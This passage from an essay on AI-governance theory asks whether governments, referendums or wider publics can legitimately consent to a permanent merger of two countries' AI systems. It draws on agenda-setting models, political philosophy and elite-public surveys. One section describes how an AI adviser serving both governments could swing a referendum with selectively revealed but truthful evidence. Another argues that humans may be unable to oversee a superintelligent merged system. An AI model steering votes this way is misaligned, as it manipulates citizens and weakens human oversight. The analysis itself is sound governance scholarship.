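If ratification makes negotiators stronger abroad, leaders should welcome tight control by their parliaments. Moravcsik argues that they usually want the opposite. Leaders care more about their position at home, and international negotiation lets them loosen domestic constraints. He identifies four ways in which this happens:

- **Initiative:** executives decide what to negotiate and when to present the result.
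- **Institutions:** parliaments often face a completed text that they cannot amend, and some agreements need no ratification at all.
- **Information:** executives know more than their opponents and can release it selectively.
- **Ideas:** executives can present a policy as necessary, or as something that respected foreign governments support.

Leaders who help each other in these ways form what Moravcsik calls an executive cartel. Putnam's main example, the Bonn summit of 1978, fits this description well. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed there to increase spending by 1 per cent of national income. He was publicly reluctant to the end but privately favoured the policy, and only his closest advisers knew that he was letting foreigners push him into something he could hardly have enacted alone. American officials sometimes invited foreign governments to press Washington harder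 to cut oil imports.

Moravcsik tested the thesis on four decisions in the history of the European Community, where executives had unusual control. He accepts that opposition is easiest where parliaments or publics vote directly on ratification, so his argument applies most strongly to a merger that executives conclude without a vote. Even if there were a vote, two governments that both wanted a merger would have reason to help each other win approval. Putnam notes that negotiators often do this, for example by aiming concessions at the other country's undecided legislators.

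### Take-it-or-leave-it proposals

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power a person gains by writing the only proposal on the ballot. Their typical case is a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and needs a majority of local voters to approve it. If the voters refuse, the budget falls back to a level set by law.

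Suppose the deciding voter's ideal budget is $10 million, and this voter dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is $8 million, the superintendent can ask for $12 million and still win. If the fallback is zero, the superintendent can ask for $20 million, because the voter dislikes that budget no more than having no schools. A worse fallback therefore lets the proposer win approval for a larger budget. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if the superintendent can raise some tax without asking them, since this removes the threat of closed schools. In another example of theirs, voters approve an expensive new bridge to replace a very bad one, although all of them would have preferred a cheaper design.

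Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's proposed budget, the district often had to fall back on a budget of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's budget in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* (2017) that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

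### The two-country merger on the ballot

Now suppose both peoples vote on the governments' merger, and rejection in either country means an arms race worth −1.50 to A's citizens and −1.30 to B's. The table compares this case with other drafts and with a better fallback, a working freeze on AI development worth −1.20 to each country's citizens. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| | Security | Welfare | Reserves | Value to A's citizens | Value to B's citizens |
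|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | | | | −1.50 | −1.30 |
| Governments' merger | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 | −1.45 | −1.27 |
| Freeze | | | | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Governments' best draft if the fallback is the freeze | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | −1.20 | −1.10 |
| Citizens' merger | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 | −1.04 | −1.04 |

If rejection means an arms race, both peoples approve the governments' merger, and the governments get the same deal they would have made without a vote. For A's citizens, the gain over the arms race is worth the same as having about 5 per cent more of everything. The citizens' merger, which is not on the ballot, would have been worth 59 per cent more. For B's citizens, the figures are 3 and 29 per cent.

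The vote still limits how bad a deal can be for citizens. If the governments had wanted to give security 0.80, welfare 0.15 and reserves 0.05, the deal would have been worth −1.89 to A's citizens and −1.61 to B's, and both would have rejected it.

If the fallback is the freeze, both peoples reject the governments' merger. The governments must then choose the draft they like best among those that would pass, which means cutting security to about 0.48. This assumes they still maximise the same 60–40 sum of their own utilities and prefer such a draft to the freeze. A's citizens are harder to satisfy, so the draft leaves them no better off than the freeze would, while B's citizens gain from A's resistance. The better fallback moves the result part of the way toward what the peoples want, without any change in the voting rules.

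### Amendments, second drafts and a choice of texts

A right to amend could do more. Moving 0.10 from security to reserves in the governments' merger would help both peoples. If they could amend the text jointly, they could keep making changes that helped both until welfare had half the resources and security had between 0.2 and 0.3. But the governments would still have to carry out the result, and like Wilson, they might prefer no deal to one that others had rewritten. The right to amend therefore works only if the governments fear the arms race enough to accept the citizens' text, or if the law requires them to.

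A second proposal does not always help voters. Suppose everyone knows that the governments will make one more offer if the first fails, and that the arms race follows if the second fails too. The governments can then propose the same merger again and win, so voters gain nothing by rejecting it the first time. A rejection can help when the governments are unsure what voters will accept. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) describes how a voter may then turn down an acceptable offer to get a better one. In Rosenthal and Zame (2022), *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, the proposer never does worse with two chances than with one, although voters sometimes gain as well.

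Repeated proposals can even make every voter worse off. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and four policies, w, x, y and z. The fallback is initially z, and the agenda setter wants w. The voters' rankings, from best to worst, are z-w-x-y, x-y-z-w and y-z-w-x, so all three prefer z to w. The agenda setter makes three proposals, and each one that passes becomes the new fallback. The setter proposes y, then x, then w, and all three pass, although the voters foresee the whole sequence. At the first vote, they know that approving y will eventually lead to w, while rejecting it will lead to x, and two of the three prefer w to x. They cannot stay at z, because two of them would always vote to leave it for y.

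Ali and colleagues show that, given enough rounds, an agenda setter can obtain its favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in standard models of policies with at least three independent dimensions, and the goals of a merged system would surely have more. The result also depends on the process having a fixed end. Diermeier and Fong (2008) find in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* that proposers have less power when legislators can keep replacing a policy they have approved, a protection that an irreversible merger would remove.

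Voters can do much better when they can choose among several drafts. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who does not know what the voter wants and may offer a menu of options. When a veto is likely enough, the proposer does best by offering every option between the fallback and the proposer's own ideal, and the voter often gets exactly what they want. If the proposer expects agreement, the menu shrinks, possibly to a single option. Governments that could count on fear of an arms race to win approval would have no reason to offer a menu, so a law would have to require one before the talks began.

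The menu would also need a rule for settling differences between the countries, because A's citizens might choose their own ideal division and B's citizens theirs. In the example the disagreement matters little, because each people values the other's ideal at −1.07, far higher than it values the governments' merger.

### Whether approval under a bad fallback is consent

A defender of the vote can reply that approval is still consent. Both peoples are better off with the governments' merger than without it, they know this, and they could have refused. Every real choice is among limited options. Putnam quotes Lynn Martin, a member of Congress who voted for an imperfect tax bill in 1986 because the alternative was no tax reform. Few people would call her vote meaningless.

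This reply is right that a yes vote shows voters preferred the deal to its rejection, but the vote does not show that they preferred this merger to others the governments could have negotiated. The objection becomes much stronger if the negotiators helped to create the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the fallback, so the proposer cannot change it. Governments negotiating a merger could change it, because the fallback is an arms race, which consists largely of what they decide to build.

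Suppose the freeze was in place and the governments let it lapse a year before the vote. The fallback's value to A's citizens drops from −1.20 to −1.50, and the governments' merger, which would have lost, now wins. A's citizens approve it even though it leaves them as badly off as if they had lost 22 per cent of everything they had under the freeze. Similarly, a landlord might shut off the heating and offer to restore it for a higher rent. Every tenant may sign because they are better off with heating, but their signatures would hardly prove that the new rent is fair.

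Blame is harder to assign in an arms race, since each government can say it was only responding to the other, and sometimes this will be true. A government that sincerely tried to keep the freeze and failed has not manipulated its voters, and its merger may be the best available way out of the race. The value of the fallback also changes with events. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states' incentives to enter an agreement may depend heavily on how far the leading country is ahead of the next, so a government could time the vote for when its people felt most exposed. It could also announce a deadline. Ali and colleagues point out that an agenda setter without a natural deadline benefits from inventing one.

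The fairest comparison is therefore between the merger and the situation that would have existed if the negotiators had not made the fallback worse. The defender's reply is strong if the merger is also better than that situation. Otherwise, the vote mainly reflects voters' fear of a danger the negotiators created.

### Voters who cannot check the system

So far the voters have known what they were voting on. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) drops this assumption. Its voters know the fallback but cannot see what the proposal contains. Moderating the proposal would therefore win no extra votes, so the proposer offers his or her own ideal. The result depends on what voters already believed, and they are more likely to approve the proposal the further the fallback is from what they want.

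In a merger, this removes even the lower limit. The governments could describe the citizens' merger in public but build the one that gives security 0.80. If voters could not inspect the finished system's goals, they might approve something worse for them than the arms race.

Lupia shows that voters can make up for some of their ignorance with simple cues. If proposing something is expensive, they can infer that the proposer wants a large change. In his laboratory elections, the outcome matched the choice of an informed majority 55 per cent of the time when voters had no cues, 86 per cent when they could see that the proposer had paid to hold the election, and 92.5 per cent when they had full information. A trustworthy endorsement also helps. In a 1988 exit poll on Californian insurance reform, people who knew only which groups supported each measure voted much like similar people who knew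 the details.

However, these cues help voters choose between the proposal and the fallback but don't improve the proposal. In Lupia's model, the proposer still offers the policy they most prefer even when voters have a reliable endorsement. Voters can influence the content of a merger only if someone can inspect the system and tell them what it will do, and they have good reason to believe that person.

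### When the same AI advises both sides

Voters might ask an AI system to explain the merger. In *AI 2027*, the AIs that proposed the main term of the deal also advised both governments. If an adviser like this wanted the deal to pass, or served somebody who did, it could influence the vote without lying.

*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who chooses which evidence the voter will see. Suppose the fallback is 0, the proposer's ideal policy is 1, and the voter's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Neither knows the voter's ideal, and each dislikes a policy in proportion to the square of its distance from their own ideal. Without evidence, the voter expects an ideal of 0 and rejects any change. If the voter could privately learn their exact ideal, the proposer would do best to offer 2/3, and the voter would accept one time in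 three.

Suppose the proposer now commissions a truthful study that reveals only whether the voter's ideal is above −1/3. Two times in three, the study finds that it is. The voter's expected ideal is then 1/3, which makes an offer of 2/3 just acceptable. The proposal is the same as before and the voter has reasoned correctly, but approval is twice as likely, and on average the voter gains nothing over the fallback.

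A shared adviser would also weaken endorsements. If a trade union, a church and a newspaper all relied on the same AI to analyse the merger, their three endorsements would be worth little more than one.

Accurate forecasting would reduce voters' influence even if every adviser were honest. Putnam remarks that negotiators who knew for certain which deals each side would ratify would never propose one that would fail. Kartik and colleagues find that a generous menu of options is worth offering because the proposer is uncertain what will be accepted. If AI systems could predict a referendum precisely, governments could offer voters the least they would accept, and every referendum would pass.

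### What it would take for a vote to transfer control

Ratification could move security from 0.64 to around 0.24 in the two-country example only if someone other than the negotiators could put a rival text on the ballot, with the same text in both countries. The governments would have to be obliged to build the winning version, or at least be unwilling to risk having no deal. Voters would need inspectors and advisers who did not depend on the negotiators or their AI systems. The vote would have to take place before the parties began replacing their own systems, while refusal was still possible.

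All of this would be easier with a tolerable fallback, fixed before the talks began and beyond the negotiators' control, because voters could then realistically refuse the merger. Such a fallback alone lowers security only to 0.48. Verification alone guarantees only that the merger is no worse than the fallback. If the fallback were the arms race and the ballot offered a single draft, security would still be 0.64, even with perfectly informed voters and an honest count.

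## Arguments about who may consent for whom

A ratification vote gives control only to the people who take part in it. In the two-country example these were the citizens of A and B, and the models gave no reason for asking only them. International lawyers have traditionally looked to governments for consent. Seventeenth- and eighteenth-century political philosophers looked to the people, and some democratic theorists look to everyone a decision affects. Others think good enough results can make consent unnecessary. An AI merger is a hard case for all these views because it may be permanent.

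### Governments as representatives of their peoples

A state usually acquires duties under international law when its government consents to them. On the simplest view, an AI merger is therefore legitimate once both governments have lawfully agreed to it. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject this reasoning because many governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights, so their consent cannot confer legitimacy. A defender could answer that requiring every state's consent at least protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that it would also let tyrannies veto valuable institutions, and that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than within them.

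This objection would apply to a merger between the United States and China, since China's government does not face competitive national elections. Democracies do sign treaties with such governments, and few people think an arms control agreement is worthless because one party is a dictatorship. But an arms control agreement mainly restrains the governments that sign it, while a permanent merger would also determine what a population may pursue long after the government that signed for it had gone.

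Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, defends a modified version of state consent. He starts from the claim that people have a right to a say in the arrangements they live under. International bodies answer to ordinary people almost entirely through states, so state consent is for now the best available way to give people that say. It works only if the states are highly representative of their people and negotiate on fair terms. Besson, in *Law Beyond the State*, also denies that consent alone gives international law its authority, but thinks a democratic argument can still give consent a role. Elsewhere, Besson adds that consent must be free, fair and informed, and must respect political equality.

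Terms can be unfair even without force or fraud. A person who demands a fortune for an easy rescue has neither forced nor deceived the drowning swimmer, yet Christiano thinks the swimmer's promise to pay creates little obligation. He also thinks a party's power over an agreement should be proportional to its stake in it. Free bargaining often produces the reverse, because the party with the least at stake can most easily walk away. He quotes the trade scholar Richard Steinberg, who reports that in world trade negotiations the United States received deeper concessions than it gave, while India, South Korea and Thailand gave much deeper concessions than they received. Bargaining weights based on the odds of winning a war have the same fault, because they give the larger share to the side with less to fear from war.

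If unfair terms cancelled consent altogether, hardly any treaty between unequal states would bind anyone, including the treaties that end wars. Christiano avoids this result by arguing that the more exploitative an agreement is, the weaker the duty to keep it. That works for ordinary treaties, because a state with only a weak duty can demand new terms or withdraw, but a merged system would enforce an exploitative agreement as firmly as a fair one.

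Christiano also limits the freedom to refuse. In his view, states have a duty to pursue certain aims, including international security, and a state that stays out of a treaty needed for those aims owes the others a reasonable explanation. If it is merely free-riding, or goes against overwhelming scientific opinion, the others may pressure it and sometimes coerce it. Supporters of a merger could use this argument against a reluctant country, since preventing a war between superhuman weapons is surely a matter of security. However, he lets states refuse and withdraw because nobody is certain how to solve these problems, and states can learn by trying different arrangements. A country would therefore have a reasonable explanation for refusing to join an irreversible merger if it objected that the merger would end all such experiments.

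Álvarez objects in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation* that this account underrates the constraints international legitimacy places on democracies themselves. Two fully democratic governments could negotiate fairly and still agree on a merger that served both their peoples and harmed everyone else.

Buchanan and Keohane share this worry, and they presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. Their standard also requires that the institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security and subsistence, that no feasible alternative offer much greater benefits, and that the institution's conduct roughly match its declared procedures and goals. Because outsiders often cannot check these points, the institution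 must also release enough information for critics to challenge its goals and the choice of whom it answers to, and it must be able to revise both.

A merged system that protected rights, brought great benefits and did exactly what the treaty promised would still fail the last requirement if nobody could change its goals. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions when the alternative is sufficiently grim, provided there is reason to believe that the institution can and will correct its faults. A merged system could correct mistakes in its methods, but it would have no reason to correct mistaken goals. The standard is also lenient for this purpose, because it applies to bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which do not try to monopolise the use of force. A system that ran two countries' armed forces would need a stronger justification.

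### Powers that only a people can give

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that even a properly elected legislature cannot give its authority away. Nobody can transfer more power than they have, and the people have given the legislature a power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". Only the people can decide who makes the laws. By this argument, if a merged system would in effect write the rules that two countries live under, a parliament would have no authority to approve it, because doing so would appoint a new legislator.

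Parliaments routinely hand powers to central banks, regulators and trade tribunals, and a principle that ruled out all of this would make most modern government illegitimate. The natural reply is that a parliament has only delegated these powers, not transferred them, if it can repeal the law that grants them. A merger of AI systems could also count as delegation, but only if the government could leave it in practice.

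A referendum would largely satisfy Locke. In his discussion of taxes, he treats a person's "own consent" as the consent of the majority, given directly or through elected representatives. But he also thinks people have no right to destroy themselves or to submit to someone else's arbitrary will, so no majority can give a ruler arbitrary power over them. On this view, citizens could authorise a merged system to apply published rules for the public good, but not to do whatever it judged best. Locke ridicules the idea that people would escape the dangers of living without a government by submitting to an absolute ruler, which he compares to protecting themselves from polecats and foxes only to be eaten by lions. The same could be said of citizens who accepted a common system with unlimited power over both countries because they feared a rival's AI.

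Constitutional lawyers still distinguish between constituent and constituted power in the form Emmanuel Sieyès set out during the French Revolution. Constituent power is the people's power to create a constitution. Parliaments, presidents and courts have only constituted power, which the constitution gives them, so they cannot replace the constitution on their own authority. Germany's constitutional court has applied this idea to European integration. By the same reasoning, a government could join a limited merger of AI systems by ordinary ratification, but would need a direct decision by the people before giving up ultimate authority.

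Jean-Jacques Rousseau defined sovereignty as the exercise of the general will, the will that a people has for its common good. He argued that a people can give others the power to carry out its will but cannot give away the will itself. On this view, citizens could instruct a merged system to execute their laws, but even a unanimous referendum could not make a permanent merger legitimate, because citizens cannot settle forever what they and their successors will want.

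One objection is that peoples have given up their separate sovereignty before, by joining larger unions, and it seems extreme to call every such union void. But citizens of countries that form a union become part of a larger people that can still change its mind, whereas handing ultimate authority to a system with fixed goals leaves no people with the power to decide. This distinction is the best reason to treat a permanent AI merger differently from a political union, and it disappears if the citizens of both countries can jointly change the system's goals.

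Firms have a weaker claim to consent on others' behalf than governments or parliaments do. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, studies the power that companies' algorithms already have over how people communicate and deal with each other. He argues that such power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to those with the authority to use it. Two AI companies that merged their systems might choose admirable goals and consult widely, but they would still need that authority. Shareholders can authorise a company to dispose of its assets, and customers can accept its terms of service, but neither can authorise it to govern people outside both groups.

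### People outside the agreement

These arguments all assume that it is clear who the people are. A vote cannot settle that question, because somebody must first decide who may vote. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. He avoided this by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most questions means nearly everyone in the world.

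Many critics find this absurd. Christiano discusses Robert Nozick's objection that such principles would give people power over others' most intimate choices. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them, but they don't get a vote on whom she marries. Christiano answers that people may pursue some interests, such as choosing friends and partners, without anyone else's permission. Other theorists narrow the principle so that only people who must obey a decision have a claim to take part in it. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, denies that the principle leads to global democracy and holds that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of their good effects.

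These criticisms are much weaker when the merged system is powerful. Two governments that create such a system are not making a private choice. If it could disarm any other country, people everywhere would in practice have to obey it, so the narrower principle would include as many people as the broad one. If the system's powers ended at the two countries' borders, foreigners would have a claim to be heard about its side effects, but a weaker claim to vote.

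A worldwide vote would have its own problems. According to Buchanan and Keohane, there is no global public that regularly discusses common questions, and no agreement that a global democracy would be desirable. Many of the states that would have to organise the vote are undemocratic. Differences in population are another problem. Christiano imagines China and Vietnam deciding their treaties by a majority vote of their combined populations. This would treat individuals equally, but the Chinese would outvote the Vietnamese on any question that divided the two countries. If each country had equal weight instead, a Vietnamese voter would have many times the influence of a Chinese one.

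Non-members could receive something other than a vote. Forethought argues that countries outside the first AGI project should get major benefits from it and credible assurances that the members will not violate their sovereignty later. Otherwise these outside countries might steal the AI, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project to stop it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two sides of democratic power: whether affected people have access to decisions, and whether those in power exercise it accountably and effectively. Benefits and assurances could improve how power is exercised, but they don't give non-members access to decisions. Assurances also offer little protection if the merged system could break them and nobody outside could respond.

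### Counting the people a coalition represents

Forethought considers what would follow if the first AGI project became a de facto world government, and prefers control by a coalition of democracies to global democracy. Part of its case is a counting argument about moral diversity. Replacing one ruler with a system that represents a hundred million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude. Expanding from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more, so the first step seems to bring most of the gain in diversity.

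This conclusion depends on counting in factors of ten. On that scale, every doubling has the same value, so going from one ruler to two is worth as much as going from four billion people to eight billion. A coalition of a hundred million people leaves out 7.9 billion, or 79 for every person it includes, yet extending representation to everyone would gain only 1.9 orders of magnitude. Replacing a dictator with a junta of 10,000 officers would gain four.

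A better defence would treat the coalition as a sample of moral views. If one person in a million holds some unusual view, a random group of a hundred million people will contain about a hundred who hold it, and enlarging the group will add few new views. But the citizens of a democratic coalition would not be a random sample of humanity. A religious or moral outlook that is common elsewhere might have too few followers in the member countries to have any practical influence. If people have a claim not to live under rulers they had no part in choosing, each person has that claim, even if someone in the coalition agrees with them.

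Even if each tenfold increase in the number of people represented adds only one point, the choice depends on the risks. Suppose autocracy scores 0, a coalition representing a hundred million people 8, and global democracy 9.9. If the coalition were certain to succeed, and an attempt at global democracy would end in either success or autocracy, the attempt would be the better choice if the chance of autocracy was below about 19 per cent. If the score were simply the number of people represented, the limit would be almost 99 per cent. Forethought addresses this risk separately, arguing that the United States would be reluctant to give up so much power and might go ahead alone if others insisted on global democracy. That argument is stronger than the one based on the number of people represented, but it concerns what is achievable and gives outsiders no reason to accept the coalition's authority.

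The count also depends on governments really representing their citizens. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee has ten to twenty members. If only their wishes counted, the arrangement would score between 1 and 1.3, no matter how many Americans had voted for the President.

Another argument rests on a survey of 24 countries. Overall, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. Forethought concludes that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. But 31 per cent is still substantial, and leaving out whole countries would also deny a say to the people there who oppose authoritarian rule.

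Within the coalition, Forethought would give each country a fixed, weighted share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could seize power by rapidly creating digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. Fixed shares prevent this, though Forethought acknowledges that they may eventually become very disproportionate. It also recommends that the arrangement be temporary, because people will design a much better world government after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. That is also a good reason to keep a merged system's goals open. Forethought describes all these conclusions as weakly held, and they concern only one scenario.

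### Authority based on results

Supporters of a merger might argue that consent is not what matters, because the merger would be justified by its results if the merged system kept the peace, cured diseases and treated people fairly. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) discusses a careful version of this kind of argument by the philosopher Joseph Raz. In Raz's "service conception", an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. For example, a ship's passengers who want to reach land may do better to follow the navigator than to study the charts themselves. They need some evidence that the navigator is good, but they don't need to understand the navigator's reasoning.

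David Estlund objects that expertise does not make anyone the boss. A passenger may be the best navigator on board and still have no right to take over the ship. The others might be foolish to ignore the passenger's advice, but the decision is still theirs. His objection doesn't depend on doubting the expert's knowledge, so it would still apply to an AI that knew far more than any person.

Someone who puts results first can reply that the right to decide has limits when lives are at stake. Few people would blame the expert for grabbing the wheel if the ship were about to hit a reef. This reply is convincing in a brief emergency, after which the expert can give the wheel back, but much less convincing as a reason for the expert to keep it permanently.

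A merger would also be hard to justify under Raz's own test. Citizens can judge a central bank by decades of inflation figures, but they would have to approve a merged system before it had any record. Trials of a less powerful version would help only if the full system behaved the same way.

Rost argues that theories of legitimacy assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which the paper calls "cognitive comparability". John Rawls wanted political power to rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, so citizens must be able to follow those reasons. Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere with you. To control that power, people must be able to recognise and contest arbitrary interference. Raz expects people to be able to assess an authority's performance. A superintelligent system might make it impossible for people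 to do any of these things.

The argument depends on the difference between opacity and incomprehensibility. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept its workings secret. COMPAS was opaque, but a person who saw its workings could have understood them. A superintelligent system's reasoning might be beyond any human even with complete access to it. Better research tools can reduce opacity, but they cannot enable humans to follow such reasoning.

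Rost argues that if overseers cannot understand a superintelligent system well enough to judge its performance, explanations, questioning and sanctions all weaken at once, because each depends on that judgment. By contrast, when a central bank explains its decisions poorly, a parliament can still question its governors and refuse to reappoint them.

The system Rost examines is a fairly favourable case. It tries to fulfil its mandate, its powers are limited, and humans have a formal right to override it and must regularly renew its authority. It still fails structurally on four of six standards. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, the gradual expansion of its powers and the danger of relying on a single system. Fixing the other two, which concern legitimacy and freedom from uncontrolled power, would require new political theory. A permanent merged system without the override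 or the renewals would do worse.

Rost considers the objection that the result is built in, because a ruler that is by definition beyond understanding must fail any standard that requires people to understand their rulers. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligent system could have passed. The more persuasive reply is that applying the standards to such a system reveals an assumption nobody had needed to state, and leaves open whether the system or the assumption is at fault.

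People can also judge some results without following the reasoning behind them. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see that a strong program has won, even though nobody can trace its every calculation. Citizens could similarly understand a merged system's goals without understanding its methods, and that might be enough for their consent. But a goal such as the flourishing of two nations has no test of success as clear as checkmate. The system would constantly have to decide what counts as flourishing, and Rost warns that it might be the only one able to tell whether the agreed measures still captured what people valued. It could also influence those measures.

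Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge the results, and having several AI systems check each other. The first suggestion would suit a narrow merger, such as one that only enforced a ban on certain weapons. The second conflicts with merging itself, because a merger replaces the separate national AIs that could have examined each other. Governments could keep another AI to audit the merged system, but one strong enough to do so might revive the rivalry they wanted to end.

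### Later generations and permanent minorities

The people with the most at stake in a permanent merger may be those who are not yet alive. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. He compared generations to independent nations and concluded that one generation cannot bind the next to its debts, laws or constitution. Using a French table of deaths, he estimated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He thought every law should therefore expire after about 19 years, when most of those who had made it would be dead. People live longer today, so the same calculation would give a longer but still finite term.

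Jefferson argued that later generations' power to repeal a law is not equivalent to the law expiring by itself, because the people cannot easily assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct change. The same reasoning favours a merged system that stops unless people renew it over one that continues unless they stop it.

James Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A generation that borrows money to repel an invasion, for instance, helps its descendants as much as itself, and nineteen years might be too short to repay the debt. He also feared the disorder that would follow if every law regularly lapsed. He thought people who live under established laws without objecting can count as tacitly agreeing to them.

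A merger that prevented a catastrophic war would resemble Madison's debt, because later generations would benefit from it enormously. But descendants can pay off a debt, whereas they could never end a permanent merger. Tacit agreement would not support such a merger either, because silence suggests agreement only if people could have objected effectively, and nobody could do that under a system that no one can change. Madison's reply therefore justifies leaving heavy and lasting burdens to later generations, but not an unalterable merger. However, the principle that each generation should govern itself gives little guidance if the alternative to merging is a war that might leave no later generation.

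Some living people have a similar complaint. In ordinary politics, a small linguistic or religious group may lose every vote, which is why many constitutions protect minorities from the majority. If 60 per cent of voters approved an irreversible merger, the other 40 per cent would become a permanent minority on that question.

Unanimous consent would remove the need for anyone to consent on another's behalf, but it is impossible at this scale. If each of the world's eight billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 8,000 would refuse. Infants and many people with severe dementia could not answer. A unanimity rule would also let any one person demand concessions in exchange for agreeing. If anyone refused, everyone would be left with the alternative to the merger, which they had not unanimously agreed to either.

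Weaker standards remain, but each has a drawback. Governments could require two thirds of the vote in each country, though just over a third of voters in one country could then keep an arms race going. They could require separate majorities among groups that expect to lose repeatedly, but someone would have to choose the groups. They could guarantee everyone certain rights and a minimum share of the benefits, whatever the bargaining weights. Or they could follow Rawls and ask whether every reasonable citizen could endorse the basic terms, which tests the terms rather than how many people accept them, but negotiators might decide who is reasonable. Regular chances to revise the merger would reduce the harm from any mistake in these rules.

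### Humanity's consent in an emergency

Rost cites the AI risk writers Anthony Aguirre, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for the claim that nobody may develop any superintelligence without explicit consent from humanity as a whole, because a few developers would be exposing everyone to an enormous risk. If the claim is right, two governments could not authorise a superintelligent merged system for the rest of the world. But they could not authorise an arms race toward superintelligence either, since nobody consented to that. The claim therefore supports stopping development more than it supports racing or merging.

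A government might answer that stopping is no longer possible. If its rival were weeks from a decisive advantage, a worldwide consultation could not finish in time. A real emergency could justify a great deal, but not a permanent change. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for emergencies, but limited them to six months and expected them to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost notes that modern emergency powers have often lasted much longer than intended, because the means of ending them were weaker than the means of granting them.

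A temporary merger would need a reliable way to end, such as a shutdown on a fixed date unless both governments, or both peoples, renewed it. If the parties could not build such a control, they would have to choose between a risky pause and a merger that might never end. Governments that foresee this choice could put it to their citizens before a crisis, asking which emergency terms they would accept and how long those terms could last without a new vote.

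## Surveys of leaders, AI developers and the public

The gap between governments and citizens in the two-country example was hypothetical. Measuring a real gap requires surveys that ask leaders and the public the same questions. Political scientists have run several such surveys on foreign policy and international institutions. Surveys about AI are newer and mostly compare the public with researchers or company staff, who might build a merged system but would probably not lead the negotiations over a merger.

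### Confidence in international organisations

Between 2017 and 2019, political scientists asked 599 leaders and about 8,900 ordinary citizens how much confidence they had in six international organisations, including the United Nations and the World Trade Organization. The respondents lived in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The leaders came from government bureaucracies, political parties, business, the media, research and civil society.

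On a scale from 0 (no confidence at all) to 3 (a great deal), the leaders averaged 1.8 and the citizens 1.4. Leaders were more confident in all six organisations, with gaps from 0.3 for the World Trade Organization to 0.6 for the United Nations. The gap was widest for bureaucrats, at 0.6, and narrowest for civil society leaders, at 0.2. Brazil had the largest gap of the five countries, while in the Philippines leaders were slightly less confident than citizens.

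The bureaucrats are probably the leaders who most resemble the people who would negotiate an AI merger. Their answers suggest that negotiators would be more willing than their publics to trust a common institution. However, leaders also had more confidence than citizens in their own national governments, again by 0.4. Differences in trust in government helped to explain the gap in most of the countries, as did differences in education, satisfaction with household finances and political values. People who help to run institutions, or have done well under them, may trust them more without wanting them to pursue different goals. The figures for leaders are also rough, because no complete list of a country's elite exists and the researchers had to fill quotas instead of drawing a random sample.

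### Whether leaders and citizens think alike

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argued in 2022 that leaders and citizens differ less than scholars often assume. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) rechecked his evidence in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. Part of that evidence came from twelve rounds of American surveys between 1975 and 2018, in which 5,741 foreign policy elites and 20,479 members of the public answered matching questions. Kertzer calculated the correlation between the two groups' answers across questions, where 1 is a perfect match. It ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences between the groups. Much of the gap therefore seems to reflect what kind of people become elites.

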